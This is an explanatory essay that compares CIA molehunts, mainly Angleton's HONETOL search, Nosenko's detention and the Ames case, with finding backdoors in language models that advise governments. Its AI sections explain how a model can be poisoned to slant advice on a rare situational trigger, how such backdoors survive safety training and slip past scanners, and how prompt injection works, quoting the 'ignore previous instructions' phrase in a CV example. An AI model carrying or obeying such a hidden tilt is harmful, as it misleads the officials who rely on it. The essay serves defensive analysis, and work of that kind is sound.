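# Finding a Corrupted State Adviser: Molehunts Compared with Backdoor Detection in AI Models

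## What a corrupted adviser is and how a search for one is judged

A corrupted state adviser is a person or computer system that a government relies on for advice and that a hostile party has secretly made to serve its own interests. If the adviser is a person, intelligence services call them a penetration or, more familiarly, a mole, meaning someone inside a government or its intelligence service who secretly works for a foreign service. The internal investigation to find a mole is a molehunt. If the adviser is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the closest counterpart is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only under a condition they chose.

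Suppose an adviser in a foreign ministry slants recommendations in any crisis involving one foreign state, State X, but otherwise gives advice as good as anyone's, whether on trade, budgets or other countries. In each memorandum on such a crisis, the adviser favors waiting over acting, slightly understates the evidence of hostile intent, and dwells on what could go wrong if the government responds. A colleague who read any one of these memoranda would find it cautious but defensible.

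Suppose first that this adviser is an official. State X's intelligence service recruited him several years into his career, pays him, and has asked for nothing except the tilt. He knows what he is doing and has to hide the meetings and the money. Now suppose the adviser is a language model, which nobody meets or pays. Somebody arranged its training so that it writes the tilted memorandum when a request concerns a crisis with State X and an ordinary one otherwise. That person needs no further contact with the model. The input that switches the behaviour on is called the trigger. It can be a fixed string of characters or, as here, a kind of situation.

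Governments have begun to give language models work of this sort. The US Department of Defense opened an internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It added a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). The department lists planning and policy among the unclassified work it expects ChatGPT to support. The platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Japan's Digital Agency is testing an application that drafts officials' answers to questions from members of parliament, and one of its modes takes political considerations into account (UA.News, *Japan tests AI app for officials' parliamentary responses*, citing The Japan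 Times).

A military system comes closer to the hypothetical. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the system was announced on 25 June 2026 and that the agents will also recommend courses of action. The department stresses that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That safeguard does less against the hypothetical adviser than it seems to, because the official in the foreign ministry never made the decisions either, but only wrote the options and put them in order.

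Speed makes it harder to check such options by hand. *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in less than a minute and scored 97 percent for viability. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. The vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand, so the gap would probably be smaller in a working headquarters. Still, a staff that gets a usable draft in a minute has little reason to spend another 19 minutes writing its own to compare.

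### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model is a very large formula that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating these steps to produce a memorandum. The formula's weights, which are learned numbers, determine how the model behaves. A large model has many billions of them.

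Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The quantity is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0.

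Developers train a model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes them in order. Pre-training uses raw internet text, which is plentiful but low in quality. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of ideal answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights towards the kind of answer people preferred when they compared several. Throughout, no one writes down a rule for handling a crisis. The model's behaviour in a crisis is encoded across its weights, and no one can simply read it off.

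So whoever can influence the examples can influence the behaviour. Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data to plant a behaviour. For the hypothetical adviser, the poison might be a batch of well-written memoranda on crises with State X, all biased the same way, among millions of ordinary documents. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text. To collect that much, developers scrape text from wherever they can. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

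Direct tampering does not rely on the developer's data. An employee or intruder with access to the weights can train the model a little further on their own examples. An attacker can also train a corrupted model and release it publicly for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned the model for their own purposes or applied further safety training.

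This persistence makes sense because training changes a model in response to the training examples, and examples without the trigger do little to change how the model behaves when the trigger is present. For the same reason, a backdoor need not impair the model's other work. When Microsoft announced a program that looks for backdoors, it compared a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and warned that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The company distinguishes such backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. A backdoor of the kind in the hypothetical consists of the same sort of numbers as the rest of the model, with slightly different values.

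A planter also has good reason to choose a trigger that seldom comes up in ordinary use, since frequent misbehaviour would reveal the corruption. A crisis with one particular state is rare enough, and it has an advantage over a secret string of characters because it arises from events, so nobody has to sneak it into the ministry.

### Prompt injection

A model with clean weights can still give bad advice if someone tampers with what it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into the model's input that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This can work because the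 model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

In the foreign ministry, the hidden line might be in a press article from State X that the model has to summarise. The model writes a biased memorandum, but its advice is sound again the next day, when the article is no longer among its documents. An investigator would find no evidence in the model's weights, because the article did not change them. The evidence is in the documents and in the log of what the model received. The closest human case is an honest official misled by a forged report, and a molehunt would be the wrong response to him too.

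In practice, corrupted inputs can be hard to distinguish from a backdoor in the model's weights when viewed from the outside. Many systems connect a model to a store of documents, and an instruction in that store can bias the advice for as long as it stays there. An insider could get the same effect by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every request. An investigator who finds a biased memorandum should therefore run the same question through the same weights with clean inputs before blaming the weights.

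### Three ways of searching

Investigators can check where the adviser came from, test the adviser, or start from the damage and work back.

Checking a person's origins means vetting him, which involves looking into his past, finances and foreign contacts before giving him access to secrets. For a model, it means a provenance audit, a check of where the training data and weights came from and who could have altered them. An audit can use cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of files that change if anyone alters the files. The publisher of a dataset posts the hashes, and whoever downloads it computes them again and compares. If an attacker has bought a domain and replaced a page, the new page's hash will not match the posted one. The comparison does not detect a tilted memorandum that was already in the dataset when the publisher computed the hashes. Vetting cannot catch a man whom State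 X recruits the year after he passes.

Investigators can test a person with a polygraph, which records bodily responses such as breathing and sweating while the examinee answers questions. They test a model by behavioural red-teaming, which means questioning it in many situations to bring out behaviour that it normally hides. Unlike a security officer, red-teamers can run one scenario a thousand times, changing only the name of the foreign state, and compare the memoranda. But somebody has to think of testing a crisis and of including State X. Even then, a difference proves little by itself, since good advice about a nuclear-armed neighbour ought to differ from good advice about a distant island.

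A search that works from traces begins after something has gone wrong. An intelligence service loses agents or sees an operation fail without explanation, and tries to find out who knew about them. A lead is any information that points an investigation towards a person or a model. In a model, the traces are irregularities in how it works. A backdoor scanner, such as the one Microsoft published in 2026, looks for them in the model's weights and outputs without knowing the trigger.

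The hypothetical adviser would be hard to find this way, whether it is an official or a model. The official steals nothing, so no agent disappears and there is no list of people with access to work through. The ministry has only a few badly handled crises to study, and governments handle crises badly for many reasons. For the model, Microsoft reports that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, but a slanted memorandum would be worded differently each time.

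### Base rates, false alarms and precision

Any of these methods will flag some advisers and clear the others, and it can be wrong in both directions. The detection rate is the share of corrupted cases that a method flags. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Neither answers the question that matters to someone who has just come under suspicion, which is how likely the accusation is to be true. That is the method's precision, the share of flagged cases that are in fact corrupted, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the people or models examined that are in fact corrupted:

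precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The numerator is the share of everyone examined who are corrupted and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are clean but flagged. Suppose a government examines 1,000 advisers, 10 of whom are corrupted, using a method with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

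| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Precision is 9/108, or about 8 percent. Eleven of every twelve accusations fall on an innocent adviser, although the method catches nine in ten corrupted advisers. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 10/109, or about 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to about 48 percent, because clean advisers are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false accusations than correct ones. Spies are presumably much rarer than one official in a hundred, so the same calculation gives an even lower precision for polygraph screening.

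A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Running another method of the same quality on the 108 flagged advisers would leave about 8 corrupted and 10 clean, a precision of 45 percent, but would miss one more corrupted adviser. That calculation assumes that the two methods err independently, which they often won't. If the questions make an examinee nervous on Monday, they will probably do so again on Thursday, and two scanners that look for the same irregularity are liable to flag the same clean model.

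Nobody knows the true base rate of corruption among officials or models. Detection rates are easier to estimate for models, because researchers can plant a backdoor themselves and see whether a scanner finds it, though a foreign service might plant one that is harder to find. A counterintelligence service has no comparable set of known spies to test its methods on, and it knows only about the past moles who were discovered. It is also unclear what to count for models, since a backdoor in one model on a platform like GenAI.mil is a single case in the base rate but could give many users corrupted advice at once.

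The remaining measure is time to discovery, which runs from the start of a compromise to its identification. The official's compromise starts on the day he agrees to work for State X, and the model's starts when the poison enters the training data or someone alters the weights, possibly months before anyone at the ministry uses it. Averages will understate the true time to discovery because they include only solved cases. They leave out moles who retire undetected, and a ministry that replaces its model every year may discard a backdoor without learning that it had one.

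## The CIA molehunt of the 1960s

James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA, its defence against foreign spies, from 1954 to 1974. In November 1964 he and the FBI began a joint search for Soviet moles among CIA staff, codenamed HONETOL. The CIA has since declassified a detailed account of the search, *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011). Barry Royden, a CIA officer, worked mainly from secret studies by colleagues who had served with Angleton or in Soviet operations. They wrote most of these studies after Angleton was forced to retire, and some had opposed him while he was in charge, which probably affects the judgments more than the dates and outcomes.

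### A single lead

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level officer of the KGB (the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service), defected in Helsinki on 15 December 1961. He told his debriefers about a mole called Sasha, who had worked for the CIA in Germany since at least 1953. He remembered the man's real surname as Polish-sounding, beginning with K and ending in "ski". He claimed to know of no other moles in the agency, and at one point he even ruled out that the KGB had anyone there at the level of a country desk.

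Officers showed him a list of employees with Slavic names, and he pointed to Klibanski. This was the birth name of Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany at roughly the right time. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA still pressed him to resign, reportedly at Angleton's urging, and he did.

In February 1964 Golitsyn supplied more details, and this time they led to the right man, Igor Orlov. He had worked for the CIA in Munich, apparently as a contract agent, under the name Aleksandr Kopatskiy (Sasha is the usual short form of Aleksandr). The journal article *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2012) describes his career. He became a Soviet agent in 1949, and the CIA took him on two years later. He helped with attempts to recruit Soviet officials, so he could betray both the operations and the people running them. By the end of the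 1950s so many of his cases had gone wrong that the CIA suspected him, and it dismissed him in 1961.

The CIA therefore identified him as Sasha about 15 years after the Soviets recruited him and 13 years after it hired him. But it had cut off his access three years earlier because of the failed operations, so Golitsyn's lead, though accurate, came too late to protect anything.

### Five names, and perhaps thirty moles

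Golitsyn stopped cooperating in September 1962 and moved to Britain the following February. When he came back in August 1963, Angleton's staff took charge of him. He now wanted full access to the CIA's personnel and operational files so that he could use his KGB experience to pick out the traitors. He also claimed that China's quarrel with the Soviet Union was a sham and that Harold Wilson, who would become Britain's prime minister in 1964, was a KGB agent.

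In October 1964 Golitsyn met John McCone, the director of the CIA. He named five CIA employees as moles, the first time he had given names, and said there could well be thirty. The agency gave him the files on the five. The next month the CIA and FBI started a joint investigation called HONETOL, which combined the names of FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and Anatoliy Golitsyn. The FBI left in February 1965 after concluding that it could not rely on Golitsyn, and Angleton's staff continued without it. The FBI broke off contact with Golitsyn in July.

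Two of the five names are still blacked out in the declassified text. The others were Orlov, Richard Kovich and David Murphy. Kovich was a case officer, someone who recruits and handles agents. Murphy headed the Soviet Division, which ran the CIA's operations against the Soviet Union. Golitsyn later added the Moscow station chief. He linked them because all had served in Berlin in the late 1950s. This was weak evidence, since Berlin was an obvious posting for anyone who worked against the Soviets, whether guilty or not.

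Nobody found anything against Kovich, and the FBI formally concluded that it had no basis for investigating him. The accusation still froze his career. The FBI also declined to investigate Murphy in 1965, and Angleton's own staff cleared Murphy in 1970 after a thorough review of his background. Angleton continued to distrust him, which according to Royden may have hastened Angleton's dismissal.

### Counting suspects and moles

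Other accounts of HONETOL give far more than five suspects. Crime Library's *James Jesus Angleton*, a popular history, says Golitsyn singled out forty officers, fourteen of whom came under close investigation. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym* page on HONETOL also gives fourteen, with no findings of espionage. The CIA's *JFK Case* (2019), which contains extracts from the agency's own history of Angleton's staff, says the staff secretly investigated more than forty serving officers. Royden mentions reports that the staff reviewed the files of "scores" of officers.

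These figures are compatible if they refer to different stages: Golitsyn named five people to McCone, the staff looked closely at fourteen, and it investigated forty or more in all. According to the CIA history, the staff kept one kind of file on each lead and another on each person who might fit a lead, and there were very few leads but very many suspects. The total could grow so large because a vague lead such as "served in Germany, name begins with K" can fit many people.

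The table gives the precision that each count implies.

| Whom the count includes | Suspects | Precision if Orlov counts | Moles found among serving staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Golitsyn named to McCone | 5 | 1 in 5 (20 percent) | 0 |
| People closely investigated | 14 | at most 1 in 14 (7 percent) | 0 |
| Officers investigated at all | over 40 | under 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) | 0 |

The 20 percent figure overstates HONETOL's precision. The CIA had identified Orlov eight months before Golitsyn included him among the five, so the October list added only four new names, all of them wrong. Including Karlow and the Moscow station chief would lower the figure to one in seven, assuming that neither of the blacked-out names is Karlow's. Orlov hardly belongs in the last row, because he had stopped working for the CIA in 1961 and the history's count covers serving officers. HONETOL was meant to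 find moles still at work, and its precision for that purpose was zero, whichever count is used.

A low detection rate is harder to demonstrate, because there may have been little to detect. David Robarge, the CIA's chief historian and one of the more even-handed writers on Angleton, knows of no Soviet penetration of the CIA in Angleton's time apart from Sasha (*Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, 2009). Cram (*Of Moles and Molehunters*, 1993) points to two other moles from those years. One, Karl Koecher, spied for Czechoslovakia, and the KGB received what he supplied. The other had spied for China over many years. Robarge faults Angleton for focusing so much on the Soviets that he largely ignored the Czechoslovak and Chinese services.

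After Angleton left, his successor assigned a lawyer to read the HONETOL files one by one. The review took a little over a year, and according to the CIA history, the lawyer found nothing of merit in any file. His finding calls for some caution because the new managers had little sympathy for the old staff. They also planned to destroy the files and keep only short summaries, which would make it hard for outsiders to repeat the review. But the FBI had reached much the same conclusion about Kovich and Murphy a decade earlier, when it had no stake in Angleton's disgrace.

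### Why suspicion was reasonable at first

Angleton had good reasons to think the Soviets might have someone inside the CIA. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had been the liaison in Washington from 1949 to 1951. Records show that he visited the CIA 113 times in those years and met Angleton on 22 of the visits, and many of their meetings reportedly ended in long lunches. In 1963 Philby fled to Moscow, having worked for the KGB all along. Decrypted Soviet messages had also shown that Moscow had about 300 assets of various kinds inside the US government during the Second World War.

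Allied services were also losing secrets to moles. George Blake worked for the Soviets inside MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Heinz Felfe did so inside West Germany's. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* describes a report that particularly worried Angleton. Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer, said the KGB knew about a West German plan that only a handful of CIA officers had been told of. Nobody could establish that Felfe or his colleague Hans Clemens had given the plan away, so Angleton had to consider a leak inside the CIA.

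Communist intelligence services had also carried out large-scale deceptions. From 1921 to 1927, Soviet intelligence ran a bogus monarchist organisation, the Trust, which drew in anti-Bolshevik exiles and took money from several Western services. In Poland, the communist security service took over WiN, a former resistance group. The CIA and MI6 parachuted money, arms and radios to it until 1952, when the Polish government exposed the deception. Angleton could cite real cases for both of his fears, moles in Western services and false allies in the East.

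Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too, given their record elsewhere. But Angleton had only Golitsyn to guide the search. A high chance that there is a mole somewhere among thousands of employees is little reason to suspect any one of them. Angleton needed specific evidence about Kovich or Murphy, and all he had was Golitsyn's reading of their files.

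Some of the apparent evidence of a CIA mole had other explanations. John Hart's *The Monster Plot*, a 1976 study that the CIA released in 2019, quotes a list of operational disasters that one officer, Leonard McCoy, thought had converted Murphy to Angleton's views. Several happened in or around Berlin, where Blake had worked. The CIA had lost many agents to Felfe's treachery alone. These losses showed that the Soviets had moles, but in the British and West German services.

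### How the reasoning ruled out innocence

The argument for HONETOL began from a theory of deception. During the war, Angleton had watched the British feed false reports to Berlin through captured German agents. This worked partly because British codebreakers were reading German messages and could see whether Berlin believed the reports. In April 1966 Angleton told his staff that the KGB must have an equivalent source of feedback, and that moles inside the CIA provided it. A KGB chief had called in 1959 for a campaign of political disinformation, and from this Golitsyn inferred that a powerful secret department now ran one across the world. If such a deception existed and needed feedback, the CIA had to contain moles, and the only open question was who they were.

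The theory also held that when Soviet citizens offered to spy for the CIA, the moles would report them to Moscow and the KGB would take control of them. From then on they would be provocations, false volunteers who serve the other side. By this reasoning, practically no Soviet source was genuine. Golitsyn was an exception because he had revealed the plot. Any defector who contradicted him was a provocation, and so was anyone who vouched for that defector. Tennent Bagley, a senior counterintelligence officer in the Soviet Division, later explained that such a scheme required a highly secret part of the KGB, independent of its known directorates.

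In 1966 a KGB officer codenamed KITTYHAWK approached the CIA and seemed to corroborate what Golitsyn had said about a mole, but Angleton decided that he too was a provocation. Angleton concluded that the KGB was trying to make KITTYHAWK credible by giving away a mole whom the CIA had already identified. He never accepted Goleniewski as genuine either, even though Goleniewski's information had exposed seven Soviet spies, among them Blake and Felfe.

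According to Hart, this destroyed the principle that intelligence officers should judge a report by whether independent sources confirm it. If the KGB may be directing every source, officers can't assume that any two are independent, so agreement between them proves nothing. In July 1964 the Soviet Division considered approaching two Soviet diplomats, Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, whom a recent defector had suggested. Other sources had also indicated that both men might be open to recruitment. The division took this confirmation as a sign that the KGB was dangling them as bait.

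A little probability theory shows what had gone wrong. Evidence ought to change one's opinion of a suspect according to the rule

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if guilty / probability of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose a defector reports that the KGB has no mole in the Soviet Division. Such a report is ordinarily more likely if there is no mole, so the fraction is below 1 and the odds of guilt fall. On Angleton's theory, if the KGB did have a mole, it would make sure to send somebody with that message. The fraction is then 1 and the odds don't change. If we also suppose that only the KGB would send such a message, the fraction is above 1 and the report raises the odds of guilt.

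Being certain that a mole existed did separate damage. If an investigator is sure that exactly one of five suspects is guilty, and has no evidence that distinguishes them, each starts with a 20 percent chance of guilt. Once he clears four, he has to conclude that the fifth is the mole, even with no evidence against that person. If he had instead allowed a 50 percent chance that none of the five was guilty, each would have started at 10 percent, and clearing four would have raised the fifth only to 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. Auditors of language models sometimes start with a similar certainty because researchers have told them that the model holds a secret, but in those exercises the model does hold one.

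Golitsyn's figure of thirty also meant that the search could not end when investigators found Sasha, the one mole he actually knew of, because there were supposedly many others.

Angleton and Golitsyn also reinforced each other's beliefs, which looked like corroboration. In August 1962 Golitsyn reportedly told his debriefers that the split between Moscow and Beijing was real. One of them wondered aloud whether it might be a Soviet trick, and Golitsyn soon said that it was. Royden suspects that something similar happened with the moles. Golitsyn had arrived knowing of no mole but Sasha, and he named the rest after contact with Angleton and reading the CIA's files. Much of what Angleton took for inside knowledge of the KGB may have been his own opinion, repeated by Golitsyn.

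Supporters of the theory could become suspects under it. In 1967 Murphy's division argued in a 125-page study that Soviet provocation always involved penetration of the opposing service. Murphy was already under suspicion on the same theory. Cram relates that Clare Petty, who worked on Angleton's staff and believed in the conspiracy, eventually concluded that Angleton was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent. It is hard to see how Angleton could have answered him without giving up the theory's premises, since Angleton had been close to Philby, had access to the secrets, and was obstructing the agency's work against the Soviets with his suspicions.

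### Nosenko's detention

The molehunt did the most harm to Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB captain who first contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. The information he gave included a lead to a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. He defected in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. Golitsyn and Angleton believed that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect its moles.

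In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko the first of six polygraph tests. The examiner later said someone had told him beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The agency accused Nosenko of lying in every answer. Reviewers who looked at the charts years later found no sign of deception on several of the key questions. Nosenko had lied about his rank and some minor matters, but poor translation accounted for some of the other supposed lies.

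A test with a fixed outcome would flag every plant and every genuine defector, so its detection rate and false alarm rate are both 100 percent. Its precision is therefore equal to the base rate. The CIA learned nothing about Nosenko from the polygraph, but it now had what looked like a scientific result against him.

The CIA held him in the Washington area until August 1965 and then at another site, in near-total isolation, until October 1967. Golitsyn advised the interrogators from behind the scenes. Who was responsible for this treatment is less clear than popular accounts suggest. The Soviet Division was formally in charge of the case, and McCone and Richard Helms, then head of clandestine operations, approved the isolation. Angleton later blamed Murphy for the way the polygraph was used. Robarge lists the claim that Angleton ordered the imprisonment among several stories about him that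 are not wholly true or that nobody can prove.

In October 1967 the CIA transferred Nosenko to its Office of Security, which ended his solitary confinement and tested him again. In 1968 the office concluded that he was who he said he was, and the FBI found no good reason to doubt him. The office also credited him with information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* cites a less impressive FBI tally of his early leads, in which 104 of 157 cases were already known, unproductive or otherwise of little use. The other 53 are still far more than Golitsyn offered on moles in the CIA.

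Hart and his colleagues, five specialists working for about six months, found nothing substantial to support the doubts and concluded that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning. Bagley never agreed. At a 2012 conference, he argued that too much about moles and deception in the Cold War was still secret for anyone to pass final judgment on Angleton (proceedings in *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, ed. Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014). He is right that archives can surprise people, but that uncertainty is also a reason to fault the CIA for locking Nosenko up in 1964 on the basis of much less information.

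### Damage to operations and morale

Angleton also rejected two of the United States' best Soviet sources. Dmitriy Polyakov, a colonel in the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), began working for the FBI in New York in January 1962 and later worked for the CIA in Burma and India. Royden ranks him among the most productive Soviet sources in the CIA's history, but Angleton regarded him as a double agent throughout. The Soviets eventually executed Polyakov after two real American moles, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, confirmed that he was a spy. Aleksey Kulak, a KGB officer who volunteered to the FBI in 1962, was also very productive, but Angleton thought almost from the start that he was a KGB plant. Doubts about a third man, Oleg Penkovskiy, who had supplied intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis, lingered in the CIA's operations directorate until a study resolved them in 1979.

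Suspicion of volunteers was especially damaging to the CIA because it relied on them. Hart found that between 1949 and 1970 nearly every human source of strategic intelligence from the Soviet bloc had volunteered. By 1966 the Soviet Division believed that at least a dozen Soviet informants or volunteers besides Nosenko were provocations. In 1968 the CIA's inspector general criticised the division for "excessive pessimism" and for claiming that the Soviet services almost never missed an opportunity.

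No one knows how many agents the CIA lost in this way. Veterans told Royden's sources that the suspicion had paralysed operations against the Soviets, while Robarge doubts that Angleton shut them down altogether. Hart had no time to search the many files on people whom the CIA might have recruited, so he based his verdict that the damage was severe on a few worked examples and the opinion of senior officers. The loss is easier to trace in the case of NICK NACK, a GRU officer who had provided twenty leads that Angleton distrusted. When the CIA followed them up after Angleton had gone, they helped to uncover Soviet military spies in France, Switzerland and Britain. The hunt for imaginary moles had probably let these spies operate for several extra years.

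The molehunt's effects on morale are harder to measure than its effects on careers. Crime Library describes officers wondering who would be next, and reports that several suspects lost promotions and raises. No suspect faced trial, so none had an open hearing in which to answer the accusation. Congress passed a special act to compensate Karlow and another to compensate Kovich's family.

The method did similar harm in Canada. Petty cast suspicion on Leslie James Bennett, a senior civilian in the security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and Angleton suggested that the Canadians consult Golitsyn. The Canadians dismissed Bennett in 1972, although he had passed his polygraph tests and there was no substantial evidence against him. Cram says the affair tore the service apart. The Canadians eventually found the real spy.

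### The lessons that the CIA drew

Royden wants no counterintelligence chief to have unchecked authority again and recommends rotating senior posts so that people with fresh eyes review the work. He also argues that no defector, however valuable, should see an agency's files beyond what he has reported. Angleton's staff broke this rule during the molehunt by letting Golitsyn, a former KGB officer, take files home. After Angleton left, officers found several packing boxes of classified material, including personnel-type files on CIA staff, at Golitsyn's farmhouse in upstate New York. Golitsyn objected to returning them because he had not finished.

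Royden's last lesson is that analytic reasoning without hard facts cannot support a firm judgment, and he compares HONETOL with the belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This lesson should not stop investigators from acting on a hypothesis, since every investigation starts with one. The problem with HONETOL was that no result could have counted against its hypothesis.

Hart traced this partly to the CIA's lack of explicit, written criteria for deciding whether a defector was genuine. Angleton also preferred to brief people orally. In twenty years his staff never produced a complete, documented report on the enormous threat it believed in, so nobody outside his circle could check the argument. The new managers who read his papers were appalled. Memories of HONETOL made the agency reluctant to hunt for moles at all.

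In 1959, before the molehunt began, an internal CIA survey recommended moving investigations of employees from Angleton's staff to the Office of Security. Lyman Kirkpatrick, then inspector general, was mainly worried that colleagues would stop trusting the counterintelligence staff if they learned it was investigating them. He did not foresee the molehunt's errors of reasoning, but the change would have put the suspects' files in front of people who had no theory to defend. Eight years later, the Office of Security took over Nosenko's case and let him out of solitary confinement.

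## Ames and Hanssen: tracing losses back to a person

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the KGB and then to its Russian successor from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from November 1979 until February 2001. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and FBI lost nearly every important human source they had on the Soviet Union, so investigators had much more evidence to work with than Angleton did. They still took years, and while searching for Hanssen the FBI tried to build an espionage case against an innocent man.

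### How anomaly tracing works

In anomaly tracing, investigators identify the operations that failed without explanation and list everyone who knew about each one. If one person betrayed all the operations, that person's name must be on every list, so the investigators keep the names that recur and drop the rest. They then look into those people's money, travel and foreign contacts.

Comparing lists of who knew about each lost operation would narrow the suspects quickly if access were random. In a service of 1,000 employees where a random 200 know of any given operation, about 40 people would know of two particular operations, 8 would know of three, and fewer than one would know of five. Real access is much less random because the same desk officers, supervisors and clerks handle case after case, so after two or three lists, further lists may remove hardly anyone.

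The method also assumes that the losses have a common cause. If there are two spies, each may have betrayed operations that the other didn't know about, and investigators who insist on finding one name on every list will clear both. The method also requires records of who read what, and the FBI's failure to keep them protected Hanssen for years.

### The CIA's losses in 1985 and 1986

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes how Ames began spying. In 1985 he headed a counterintelligence branch in the CIA division covering the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He checked whether Soviet sources were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered them, so he could learn the identities of nearly all of them. Facing a costly divorce, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington on 16 April with a letter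 asking for $50,000, which the KGB paid him a month later.

On 13 June Ames handed over documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources. He had carried the documents out of headquarters in plastic bags. He later said he betrayed these people partly to protect himself, because sources inside the KGB were the most likely to learn about him and tell the CIA.

The CIA had authorised Ames to cultivate Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the Soviet embassy, as a possible source. At their lunches, Chuvakhin gave Ames cash, usually $20,000 to $50,000 at a time.

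CIA officers soon learned that the Soviets were arresting one source after another, and they counted the damage in different ways. A memorandum of November 1986 listed 45 Soviet and East European cases that had failed or showed signs of trouble. By mid-1988 the investigators had concluded that 16 recruited sources were lost. Their final report, in March 1993, put the damage at up to 30 CIA and FBI operations. The Soviets executed ten of the sources.

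Another man, Edward Lee Howard, caused some of these losses. The CIA had trained him for a post in Moscow before dismissing him in 1983, and in 1985 he took revenge by telling the KGB what he knew. Of the 16 lost sources, he had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six.

The CIA Inspector General, who investigated the case after Ames's arrest, lists three theories that officers considered for the losses that Howard's betrayal could not explain. The sources or their CIA handlers might have made mistakes, the KGB might have broken into the agency's communications or its Moscow station, or there might be a mole.

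A senior official who reviewed the failed cases for the CIA's director, William Casey, supported the theory of mistakes. He reported that each case had its own problems that could explain the failure. But a reviewer can find faults in almost any operation once he knows that it failed. If such faults gave each of the six sources a one in ten chance of arrest in those two years, the chance of losing all six would be one in a million. That figure would mean little if the six were an unlucky few among hundreds, but in January 1987 the Soviet Division's counterintelligence chief wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case producing anything worthwhile.

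In late 1985 the CIA tested the theory of a break-in by probing its own communications, and saw no reaction from the KGB. Then, in December 1986, a Marine guard named Clayton Lonetree confessed that he had had a relationship with the KGB while serving at the Moscow embassy. A fellow guard said that Lonetree had let KGB officers into the building but later withdrew the statement. The CIA's investigators still spent months on it. By the end of August 1987 most of them had given up on it, and their leader said they were back to square one.

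The KGB encouraged these mistakes. It spread word among its own officers that Howard was to blame, and it made arrested sources contact Americans as if they were still free. In June 1988 one of its officers gave the CIA an account of five of the cases Ames had betrayed, blaming each loss on poor technique. The CIA spent much of the next two years analysing that account.

Angleton had feared this kind of deception. The fact that it had now happened does little to vindicate him, because he had simply assumed it. The investigators in the 1980s had to explain the deaths of sources, and they checked the KGB's stories one by one. They recognised that some were false, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that this brought them closer to asking whom the KGB was protecting.

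### From 198 names to one

The CIA formed its first team dedicated to the losses in October 1986, with four members, two of them retired officers. The team drew up no formal list of suspects and did not fully study the operations that had survived. Such a study could have helped to clear people, because if the KGB had left alone all of the dozen operations a suspect knew about, he was probably not the mole.

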